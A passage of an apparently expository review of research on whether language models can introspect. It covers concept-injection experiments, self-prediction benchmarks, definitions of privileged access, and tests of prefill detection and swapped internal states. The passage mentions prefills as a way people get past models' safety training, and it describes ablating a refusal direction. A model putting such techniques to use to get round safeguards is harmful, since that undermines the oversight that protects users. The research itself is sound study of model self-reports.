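They also split each concept vector into two parts. One part consisted of directions that, averaged over many contexts, make the model more likely to say particular words now or later. This part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance but produced correct reports nearly as well as the pure word directions. The rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength. So a model may be able to report only a small part of what its activations contain.

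*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured detection itself in open models and found no false positives with the standard prompt. With a fairly weak injection, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections, and both detected and correctly named 4.6%. After the researchers removed a direction in its activations linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and detection with correct naming to 24.1%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. Models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and this seems to hide some of what they can detect. Lindsey's footnote allows for this situation, where a model has the ability but its response doesn't demonstrate it.

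The base version of Gemma, before the training that turns it into an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Its claims therefore carried no information about its state, even though no earlier output had influenced them.

### Stricter tests

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models must predict their own behaviour, for example by giving the third word of the answer they would write to a question. A model that could draft the answer first would only have to count to the third word, so the benchmark forbids written reasoning and requires an immediate prediction.

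This prevents the model from reading its answer as text, but it could still work out the answer internally and identify the third word from that. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this possibility self-simulation. Lindsey prefers to call such abilities self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

Another task in the same benchmark shows a model one of its own responses and asks which of several similarly worded questions produced it. The model has to infer the user's prompt, which isn't an internal state, from its own output. Naphade and colleagues count this as "inverse" introspection because it requires the model to reason about how it tends to respond. Lindsey's requirement would exclude the task however well the model did.

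*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* adopts all four of Lindsey's criteria and enforces internality more strictly than the original experiment did. Each prompt lists ten words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, without changing the visible text, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no earlier part of its answer to read, and nobody has to judge whether it claimed to detect the injection before or after writing a word that revealed the concept.

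Three small open models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On prompts without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. When the labels were shuffled digits, the Llama model answered "none" on only 13% of the prompts without an injection. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that worked best out of a large vocabulary. The study provides good evidence that some injected states can reach a report without passing through text, but little evidence of how common this is.

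### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed a detection in the control trials. With an injection, Qwen claimed a detection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's rates were lower, though well above the failed replication's rate of 0 in 400.

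Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. If the models had partly detected the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "river" or "boat" for "ocean". Instead, they named common, concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is.

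The timing is also consistent with this. Wrong names came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the injection layers. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. They attribute correct names mostly to ordinary steering, in which the vector keeps pushing the model towards a word such as "ocean" until the model produces it. This is very close to Lindsey's "love" example, which the fourth criterion was meant to exclude. Lindsey also regards the noticing as the interesting part, and finds it unsurprising that a model then talks about the concept.

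The raw detection rate overstates Qwen's ability to detect injected thoughts. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At the layers where it said yes more often about itself, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of replies at one setting. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made this or any of the other absurd claims tested, so some of the effect remains.

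*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* seems to contradict the content-agnostic account. When the study replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size, the models named a position about as rarely as they did with no injection. The paper infers that the mechanism responds to what is injected and not merely to the fact of an injection. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the study screened the concepts for success but not the random vectors. But Lindsey also found random vectors harder to notice, and so did *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random vectors, but it named the right concept only 3.3% of the time.

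These findings are compatible because the choice of injected vector can affect whether the model notices the injection, even if the model has no access to the vector's meaning when it answers. Similarly, a smoke alarm responds to some kinds of smoke more than others but can't identify what is burning.

Another experiment by Lederman and Mahowald separates the routes directly. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced this with the concept word, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Without an injection, neither model claimed to detect an injected thought, so an odd word in its own text was evidently not enough to prompt that claim.

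With an injection, the visible word helped more with naming than with detection, raising Qwen's rate of correct names by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In a reply such as "Yes, I detect a thought about bread", the "yes" can therefore come mainly from the internal route and the "bread" partly from the text route. One has to apply the internality requirement to each claim in such a reply separately.

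## Whether an outside reader of the same text would do as well

Song and colleagues argue against the lightweight account with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and hands him the thermometer. The man reads it and says he has a fever. His statement is true, and the fever helped cause it through the thermometer, so Comșa and Shanahan would have to call it introspection. Few others would, because the experimenter could read the same thermometer and reach the same conclusion.

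Song and colleagues therefore define introspection by comparing a system with an outsider. On their definition, an AI system introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They assume a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. In symbols, let $R$ be the reliability of a process, $C$ its computational cost, and $Q$ the set of processes available to the third party. A process $p$ counts as introspection if

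$$R(p) > R(q) \quad \text{for every } q \in Q \text{ with } C(q) \le C(p)$$

A process can count as introspection even if it makes mistakes, provided that an outsider using the same amount of computation would make more. A model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote fails this test, because anyone else could do the same. It would pass if it could infer its temperature from an internal configuration that outsiders could read only by using much more computation.

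This definition has a practical motive. People would like to ask models about themselves instead of testing them from outside, which is only worth doing if the answers contain something that outside testing would miss. Song and colleagues accept that their definition won't fit every intuition about introspection.

### The temperature test with other judges

Song and colleagues first checked how well models judge their own temperature. Comșa and Shanahan had asked for a sentence about elephants. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with no adjective, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of these nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 responses per model. The model then reflected on its sentence and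 ended with HIGH or LOW, as before.

All four models nearly always output HIGH when the adjective was "crazy" and LOW when it was "factual", whatever the actual setting. The subject of the sentence had less effect, though three of the four models output HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second study also used other models as judges. It took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above. All four models, now running at temperature 0, read each sentence with the request that prompted it and guessed the writer's temperature. The researchers compared three kinds of guess: the writer's own, made straight after writing the sentence; the same model's, made when the sentence was presented as an unnamed model's work; and the other models'. None was more accurate than chance, and the writers did no better than the other models.

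*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites this result as a sign that apparent introspection may be general reasoning about how models behave. That fairly describes what the four models seem to have been doing, but the study is a weak test of privileged access. Low and high temperatures were equally common, so a judge who calls every crazy sentence HIGH and every factual one LOW gets exactly half of those sentences right, and they make up two thirds of the total. Even if that judge got 70% of the rest right, the overall score would be only 57%. When everyone scores close to chance, we can't tell from a tie who has better access. The writers were also at a disadvantage, because those that wrote at high temperatures had to reason and answer at them too.

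### Whose state the text describes

Zakharova also suggested testing models on each other's sentences, but only in passing, because Zakharova's main objection doesn't depend on who would win.

Suppose a woman writes a paragraph about elephants and is then asked to judge, from the paragraph alone, whether she felt confident or anxious while writing it. The paragraph is disjointed, so she correctly answers "anxious", but she would have said the same about a stranger's disjointed paragraph. Her evidence supports the claim that the writer was anxious. To conclude that she herself was anxious, she also has to believe that she wrote the paragraph. If somebody has swapped the pages, she could be right about the writer's anxiety but mistaken in thinking that she was the writer.

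Philosophers call this an error through misidentification. A judgement is immune to it if the person making it can't be right that *someone* is in the state and wrong only about who. In Sydney Shoemaker's standard example, a hungry person can't wonder whose hunger it is. Someone who feels their arm moving doesn't have to work out whose arm it is, but someone who sees an arm moving in a mirror that reflects several people does. Immunity only rules out claiming somebody else's state as one's own. Some psychiatric patients make the opposite mistake and attribute their own thoughts to another person, and Zakharova notes that such cases don't undermine the immunity of introspection.

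Shoemaker held that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, so there is no step at which to pick the wrong person. Gareth Evans appealed instead to the source of the information, because some channels, such as bodily sensation, normally carry information only about oneself. The two views differ over unusual cases. If a surgeon could give a man somebody else's memory of a day at the beach, the man might mistakenly say "I was at the beach". For Shoemaker, the possibility of this mistake would show that memory involves identifying a person. Evans would say that the man has only a "quasi-memory", and that real memory remains immune to this mistake.

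Zakharova argues that a model's judgement of its temperature rests on the wrong kind of information, since the text is public and the model would read another model's sentence in the same way. A prefill can easily lead the model to mistake someone else's text for its own. But the internal route isn't obviously safe either. An operator could load a model's cache with stored states from a differently trained version of the same model, and the model might then report the other version's plan as its own, as in the beach memory case. On a strict reading of Shoemaker, no report of an earlier state that comes from the cache would be immune to this kind of error. Evans's reply would be that the swapped cache is a deviant case. Defenders of the text route can say the same about prefills, because the text in a model's turn normally does come from that model. Their reply is less convincing, since the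 model reads its own turn and the user's with the same abilities and has to rely on the belief that this turn is its own.

It is also doubtful that public evidence always leaves room for misidentification. Kammerer and Frankish imagine people who see red when they are angry. These people rely entirely on public evidence, but they don't need to wonder whose anger the red represents, because their brains use this channel only for their own anger. A company could do something similar for a model by preventing anyone else from writing in its hidden reasoning. The model would then not need to work out whose text it was reading there, but its guesses about temperature would be no more accurate, and an outside reader with the same text could guess just as well.

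Zakharova acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether introspection must be immune to this error. There is good reason to require immunity if introspection is essentially first-personal, but much less if the question is whether a model's self-reports are informative, because an immune report can still be wrong about the state it describes.

### Models that predict themselves and each other

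In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already compared models with outsiders, but neither side had a text to judge, because the questions were about answers the models hadn't yet given. For example, a model might see "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second character of what it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

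The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. For each one, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on tasks that neither had seen in training. An outsider can learn the first model's habits from such examples. If the first model still predicts itself better, it is presumably using something besides the examples.

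GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, each predicted its own behavior better than other models could. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by self-simulation, working out "Fuji" internally first. This would explain why the models failed on longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint, or a question such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer.

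In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to the model's internals. They trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular internal features, and to predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: B" would change an answer to a multiple-choice question. The first three rows of the table are from Binder and colleagues, and the last two are from Li and colleagues. All scores are out of 100.

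| What the models had to predict or describe | The model itself | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would change its answer under pressure | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |
| How Qwen3-8B's answer would change without a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| What Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to | 76.2 | 77.0 (Llama-3-8B), 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |

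The last row fits poorly with the view that privileged access is access to oneself. Llama-3-8B described the features of its close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Li and colleagues found that explanations improve as the activations of the explaining model and the explained model become more alike. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes this to architecture, because a model already works in its own system of internal representations, while an unrelated model has to learn to translate them first and a close relative has little to translate.

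*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an outside reader. It describes experiments on odd behaviour collected from ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30. They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions, which they put to a model as a follow-up to the original conversation. Here, the question would be whether different parameter names would have changed the model's description.

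Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on 23,944 questions about their own behaviour and, separately, on the same number about the other model's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. On this task, Claude Opus 4.8, an outside reader with no such training and only the text of the conversation, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same pair of models. Such advantages may be fragile. Alternatively, both models may have to learn the target's general habits before the target can benefit from anything private. Learning those habits would take longer with varied conversations than with a single kind of hint.

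Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage, in explanations. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain the decision. Other models then predict its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

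$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The researchers then replaced the explanation with one from a model of a different family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanations did better in all five families tested, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). These differences are small. If the predictors were right 80% of the time without an explanation, 1.7 points would mean about one extra correct prediction in 300.

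Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They allow that some of the advantage may come simply from having more text, namely written reasoning that the outside explainers didn't see. The Gemma models don't write such reasoning, so extra text can't explain their result. But a model that gives chest pain a lot of weight will probably mention it in its explanation and also rely on it for the next patient. Its explanation could then be more useful than an outside explainer's even if it didn't draw on the process behind the first decision.

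### When the input gives the answer away

Some experiments ask models to report facts that researchers have extracted from the models' activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that two such tasks don't require access to internal states, although the facts seem like ones only the model could know.

One team recorded a model's activations while it read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. The team gave each description one of two labels based on these activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel later gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. When the labels came from the main directions of variation in the activations,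 the classifier matched or beat the model. They then made a second version of the task with labels that still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the descriptions. Llama's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

The second task concerned conflicts between a model's learned facts and its prompt. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then be given a passage that puts it in Rome. Another team had measured how strongly the activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three levels and asked models to predict the level. The new classifier was given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the passage. Llama 3 70B scored 46% on the remembered answer and 54% on the one in the prompt, while the classifier scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, while the classifier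 scored 57% and 50%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also returned to concept injection, where the text gives a reader no evidence of the injection. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often reported an injection in the new trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt was the cause, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel conclude that these models may be detecting that something is unusual, without detecting a change to their activations. The models still beat a reader on the original task, but a rather crude kind of detection could be enough for that, so the researchers regard privileged access as necessary for introspection but not sufficient.

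### Who the third party is

Song and colleagues' definition depends on what goes into $Q$, the set of things a third party can do. If $Q$ includes asking the model, then nothing ever introspects under this definition, because asking takes exactly as much computation as the model's self-report and is exactly as reliable. The same would be true of people, since a doctor can ask a patient where it hurts.

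Excluding the question isn't enough, because the third party might have a copy of the weights. With the weights and the full context, they could match the model's reliability using the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues could count having the weights as special knowledge of the situation, but then whether a model introspects would depend on who has its weights. Anyone can download Qwen3-8B, while OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private, so the same internal process could be introspection in GPT-4o and not in Qwen. If GPT-4o's weights leaked, it would stop introspecting even though nothing inside it had changed.

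Even an outsider without the weights can often run the model. In Binder and colleagues' test, anyone who wants to know the second character of Llama's answer can give Llama the prompt and look. This is almost perfectly reliable at temperature 0 and should take no more compute than asking Llama to predict the character. Llama's own predictions were right less than half the time. Binder and colleagues say that this leaves their tasks with no practical use. Yet Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged access, so they must have in mind an outsider who can't run the model on the question.

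A study by Plunkett and colleagues, reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, shows that an outside reader's success can depend on how much of the model's output they see. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between items such as flats and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, using random weights for the items' features. In a fresh conversation, the model's statements about these weights correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o without the training. An observer who saw only that conversation couldn't have known the weights, but one who collected a few hundred of the model's choices could estimate them statistically, as the researchers did.

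Belinda Li, the first author of the study on internal features, takes the opposite approach to this restriction in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Li gives the observer equal resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs, so that a model gets no credit for simulating itself and describing the result, because the observer could run the same simulation. Li also lets the model write some reasoning first, as long as another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone. Li's test is more permissive about text than Lindsey's internality requirement, and stricter about simulation than Binder and colleagues are. But an observer with free access to the model's outputs could ask the model for its explanation, so Li also needs some rule against that.

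It seems best to treat privileged access as relative to an observer. A model can have an advantage over a stranger who reads one conversation, a smaller advantage over one who has studied thousands of its answers, and none over a copy of itself. Anyone who reports an advantage therefore has to say which observer the model outperformed.

### Whether cost is the right measure

Comparing the amount of computation used is meant to stop an outsider from winning by brute force. Song and colleagues distinguish computation from expense in general, so a system doesn't lose its claim to introspection just because it runs on inefficient hardware. But the measure can unexpectedly favour the outsider. Llama-3.1-8B needs roughly eight billion multiplications to produce one token, while a simple probe that reads one of its activation vectors needs about four thousand. For any state that such a probe can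 detect reliably, the outsider needs far less computation, provided that they have access to the activations and somebody has already trained the probe. The definition doesn't specify whether the computation used to train it counts.

If a self-report stops counting as introspection once an outsider has a better method, a model could introspect on its confidence on Monday and stop on Tuesday because a laboratory had published a good probe. That would be strange for a mental ability. The definition makes more sense as advice about when to rely on self-reports, which become less valuable once there is an instrument that needs less computation. Song and colleagues mostly want the definition for this purpose, and it works reasonably well for that.

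Extra resources don't always help the outside reader, either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma's activations while it predicted the effects of changes to the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools often changed its predictions, but made them worse about as often as better.

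### What a tie leaves open

In the accountant example, the user could guess the word from the phrase about financial records, and so would do as well as the model even if the model had used its stored *accountant* features. Such ties are especially likely when the text is very informative, as in many of Karvonen and colleagues' conversations, or when nobody can do the task, as in the temperature study.

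The classifiers in *Can LLMs Introspect?* have the same limitation. They show that the input was enough for the task, not that the models relied on it. The results with altered labels are better evidence of what the models relied on, because Llama's accuracy fell sharply once the meaning of the descriptions no longer helped.

If a model judges its own text better than outside readers do, that is also ambiguous evidence of introspection. A model that could run Mikhaylovskiy's calculation on its own text would beat most outsiders at judging its temperature, because the method works best with the writer's own scores. But it would still get all its information about the temperature from the text, and would only be reading that text better than they did. This could count as introspection under the definition that Song and colleagues propose, although they meant their own example of a model judging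 its temperature from its writing as a case that doesn't meet the definition.

To find out which route a model used, a researcher has to change its internal state while keeping the text the same. Kind (2025) proposes such a test in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*. Models in different internal states receive the same text, and each has to give a one-token answer that fits its own state. Temperature can't be tested this way, because it leaves no trace except in the text. Kind suggests training a model to write ellipses instead of full stops and then asking it how its training changed it. If it answers "ellipsis" more often than other models given the same prompt, the difference must come from the model. But Kind recognises that the training might merely have made the word "ellipsis" more likely.

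Kind expected current models to fail, but became more optimistic after a reader pointed to work by Binder and colleagues. Binder's team had taken a version of GPT-4o that could already predict its own answers and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it behaved. None of the new examples involved predicting its own answers. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

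## What a model draws on besides the text when it reads its own words

When Binder's team retrained GPT-4o, they changed how it responds to everything, including questions about itself. A narrower intervention changes only the states the model has stored for one conversation, leaving the weights and the text as they were.

### Disowning a forced word

Lindsey ran a test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

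A bystander could have said the same, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added the concept vector for *bread* to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the forced word. The transcript was the same, yet Claude Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word. It sometimes claimed it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for thinking of it. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so odd that the model then backed away from it. Lindsey still counted such replies as accepting the word, so the measured effect is on the model's first answer, which was not always its final position.

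Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, with several controls. Injecting an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the injected concept had to match the forced word. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten what it had read. In the most informative control, Lindsey moved the *bread* vector to the question after the forced word, where it made no comparable difference. If the vector had merely made the model more inclined towards bread, it should have worked in either place.

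### Working it out again or looking it up

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether it meant to say "bread". It could ignore its earlier state, reread the sentence and work out what it would have said. Or it could consult its stored "intention", meaning the next-word prediction it had computed before "bread" appeared.

Rereading the words and consulting the stored prediction normally give the same answer, because the model computed that prediction from the preceding words. The injection changes what is stored but not the words, so a model that started again from the words would still find "bread" out of place. Opus 4.1 changed its answer, so it must have drawn at least partly on what it had stored.

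The stored states range from little more than the words themselves in the lowest layers to something closer to a decision about what to say next in the higher ones. An injection changes the layer where the researcher adds it and the layers above, but not those below. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway up, so the model was using something more processed than the raw words. Injecting two thirds of the way up had worked best in the injected-thought experiment but was ineffective here, and Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. For the forced word, Lindsey suggests that some attention components compare the word that appeared with the one the model had predicted. This check would help with ordinary prediction by showing how predictable the text has been so far, and it would help a model spot prefills that people use to get around its safety training.

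Kind, on the blog kindgracekind, finds the result intriguing but unsatisfying, because altering the model's states might change what it reports without showing how it normally spots a forced word. Similarly, planting a false memory in a witness would change the testimony, but it wouldn't show that the witness usually testifies from memory rather than from the case file. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how much models rely on stored predictions in ordinary use, but it doesn't undermine the narrower conclusion that Opus 4.1 can use them.

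Kind would prefer a test that doesn't alter the model's internals. One proposal is to generate some text, put a few extra spaces in front of it, and see whether the model gets worse at detecting foreign words. The spaces shift every token, so the text no longer comes from an unbroken run of the model's own predictions. But the model would recompute its predictions from almost the same words, and they would probably fit the text almost as well. If the model could still detect foreign words, we would learn little about which method it had used.

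### Removing the concept before asking

In the injected-thought experiment, Lindsey kept adding the vector throughout the model's reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed it before asking anything, so that only the stored states could carry its influence. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and injected a concept into the middle third of its 64 layers while it processed the first turn of a conversation. This turn was a message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply of only a pair of curly brackets, so the text of the reply could not reveal the concept. In a second message, the researchers asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

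Without further help, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message. The document explained how stored states carry information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. These figures are probabilities, not counts of answers, and almost all answers sampled without the document would have been "no".

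On its own, the document telling the model it can introspect raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so it didn't simply encourage the model to say yes. Documents of similar length on other subjects, including the history of human introspection and growing vegetables on a balcony, helped much less with this wording of the question.

The injection might also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, the researchers asked 24 factual questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it changed more than it did on the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from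 the injection making the model less certain. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors.

The stored states also contained information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, reshuffled each time, and asked for the number of the injected one, so a lingering tendency to say a word such as "programming" wouldn't help it choose the right number. They read its answer from a layer near the top, since the signal weakens in the last few layers. Under the most successful prompt, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". However, the model was biased towards some concepts. Under another prompt, it gave "programming" an average probability of 43% across all nine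 injected concepts, so its near-perfect score on that concept is weaker evidence than it looks.

The explanatory document had very different effects on other models. The table gives accuracy on the yes-or-no question, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
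| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did well until it read that models can introspect. After that, it gave "yes" a probability of 97% even without an injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies a probability of about 73% with an injection, so the injection now made "yes" less likely. Llama's answer still depended on its stored states, but in the wrong direction, so its report was causally connected to an internal state without describing it accurately.

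Qwen-32B also did well without a document when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Its accuracy was 68%, or 84% when they added meaningless Latin filler. But the lingering concept could directly produce a "yes" to that question without the model detecting anything about its own state. When the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had retrained its weights, it did about as well as when they told it the truth, so it evidently couldn't identify what they had done to it.

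### Swapping the states behind the question

Injection puts a model into a state that no text would have produced. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) used states from a real conversation instead. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was an even chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question, check its answer for signs of this, and then judge it "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

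The researchers wrote eight pairs of questions, on subjects ranging from sports to philosophers. In each pair, one question left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Both questions had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the states stored for one with those stored for the other without changing a word of the transcript.

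In one version, Llama answered the open question freely and correctly said that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then swapped in the states from the haggis question, and Llama changed its verdict to "prefilled". They tried the swap at several moments, and for all eight pairs it worked at one or more of them. When the swap took effect from the first token of the answer, it worked for five of the eight.

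The other version started with a real prefill. After the open question about food, the researchers began the answer with "Haggis is", and Llama correctly flagged it. They then swapped in the states from the question about haggis. They tried this on the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 56% and 99%, fell below 1% for four of the subjects and to 16% for chemical elements. Together, the two versions rule out the idea that any tampering makes the model more likely to report a prefill, because here tampering made it less likely to.

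The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. Llama therefore seems to make the comparison when it judges the answer, not while writing it. The reasons it gives don't include this comparison. In one transcript, about a colour, it wrote that its first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions included looking for changes of style, so it may just have been following them.

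G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the user's question as holding the model's intention. Llama does seem to have one, since across 50 answers to each open question it settled on the same topic much more often than the base model did. But those states also carry the content of the question, so after the swap the model is in effect checking its answer against a different question. "Haggis is" would be a natural way to answer a request to describe haggis, and an answer about pizza would not. A stranger who saw the other question would reach the same verdicts without knowing anything about the model's intentions.

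The forced-word experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, because Lindsey added a single concept and left the rest of the sentence's states in place. But a *bread* vector might still make the sentence seem related to bread. Swapping states between two runs of the same open question wouldn't help, since the same words produce the same states. Researchers would need to find the part of those states that represents the planned topic and change only that.

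### Reading one's own text with less surprise

A model can also recognise its own writing without anyone tampering with its states. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain a model is about each next token as it reads. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of a model's prediction is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat replies, its median entropy was 0.02, so it was usually almost certain of the next token. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74, about the same as choosing among six equally likely tokens.

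Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so a better comparison uses replies to the same questions. Five models from different companies each answered 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, and then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on the assistant version's answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

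The model's familiarity with its own style could explain this, in which case it would be using only the words and its general habits. G. and Lindsey also found that the model's plans had an effect. Llama was more uncertain over the next few hundred tokens when the prefill "Haggis is" followed the open question than when it followed the request to describe haggis. In the base model, the effect was reversed, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an otherwise open subject.

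The researchers traced part of the mechanism to surprise, which for any token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given it. The model's activations encode how surprising recent tokens were. When the researchers pushed these activations towards high surprise, the model's next predictions became less certain, and pushing towards low surprise made them more certain. Surprise can't be determined from the text alone, because it depends on both the token that appeared and what this particular model predicted. A model that tracks surprise is therefore comparing its own words with its own predictions.

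Llama's verdict on prefills didn't use this record, however, even though the record bears on whether Llama wrote the text. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect.

Low surprise isn't enough for self-recognition either. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same Llama model one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model read each one without any states from the time of writing. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of 85% to 88% and almost never claimed human-written ones. It also correctly disclaimed famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, although it predicts their words with very little uncertainty. But it was about as confident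 that it had written summaries that came from its base version, so it may be recognising the kind of summary it would write rather than the specific ones it wrote.

Clues in the text can be superficial. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of prefills that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms. In other tests, it cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had added, and removing the tags changed how often it denied writing the text.

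### From surprise to a temperature estimate

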